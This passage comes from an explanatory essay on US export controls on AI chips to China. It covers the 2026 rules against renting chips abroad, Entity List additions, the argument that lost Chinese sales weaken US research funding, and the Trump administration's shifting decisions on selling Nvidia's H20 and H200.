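Chinese developers can rent chips without smuggling them. The chips stay in a data center abroad, such as in Malaysia, and the developer uses them over the internet. In 2023, BIS only asked for comments on this practice, and it took three more years to act.

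On 16 November 2026 the administration issued a rule that forbids Chinese companies to rent large quantities of the AI chips they are not allowed to buy. Exporters now also need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The rule revived neglected Biden-era restrictions intended to stop Chinese shell companies from getting TSMC or Samsung to make AI chips for them. BIS issued the rule, but Rhodium Group says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List.

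In the *Foreign Policy* analysis *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Dent (2026), a fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, called the new rules the most serious attempt yet to close the loopholes but thought significant ones remained. Renting is easier to police than smuggling in one respect, because a cloud company keeps control of its chips and can cut off a customer. But the company may not know who the customer really is, as the Megaspeed case suggests.

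### Lost sales and research

Chip companies fund research from what they earn, and those with a larger market generally invest more. Controls that cut US firms off from China might therefore eventually damage the lead they are meant to protect. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts restrictions on sales to China's military but calls closing the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

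An article in Lawfare cites Federal Reserve research that found that chip export controls had reduced the market value of US companies by more than $150 billion, and that Chinese firms had switched to other suppliers, some of them Chinese. Market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so the fall does not measure how much research, if any, US companies gave up.

Nvidia's case is evidence against the objection. Nvidia, one of the companies Iyengar found outwardly calm in 2023, went on to become the most valuable in the world. Its market value reached about $5.7 trillion in October 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* (2026), and was still about $3.8 trillion after a steep fall in November. A company that valuable can pay for all the research it wants. The objection is stronger for US toolmakers, which did not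 have the same boom, and it would apply to Nvidia too if demand outside China fell.

One answer is for the government to pay for some of the research. The Lawfare article proposes an industrial policy to match the ambition of the controls. Wessner (2026) reaches a similar view in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report published in September. He finds that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting US leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. His conclusion is closer to Raimondo's "speed bumps" than to Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead.

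### Trump's decisions on Nvidia

The second Trump administration has changed course several times. In April 2025 it announced a ban on the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In July it reversed the ban, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their China sales in exchange for export licences. Jennifer Lind, who co-wrote the CoCom study, told Fortune (2025) that the deal suggested bans were based on "political whim and personalist politics" rather than any calculation about China's military power.

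On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* records. This was a much bigger concession because the H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its total processing performance is more than three times the 4,800 at which the US normally refused export licences under the 2023 rules. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing*, an opinion article in a publication unconnected with Iyengar's magazine, welcomed the decision as an admission that restricting chips with broad civilian uses brought little security.

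The administration lifted the outright ban in January 2026 and imposed a 25 percent charge on sales. Months later, there had been no sales. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testified that none was yet final and that China's own policy was an impediment, according to a Washington Times opinion article written after Trump took Huang to Beijing. China's reluctance to buy is a problem for those who hope to keep it dependent on US chips.

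Congress may soon limit the president's discretion. McGuire expects it to pass the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act before the end of 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the restrictions on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China.
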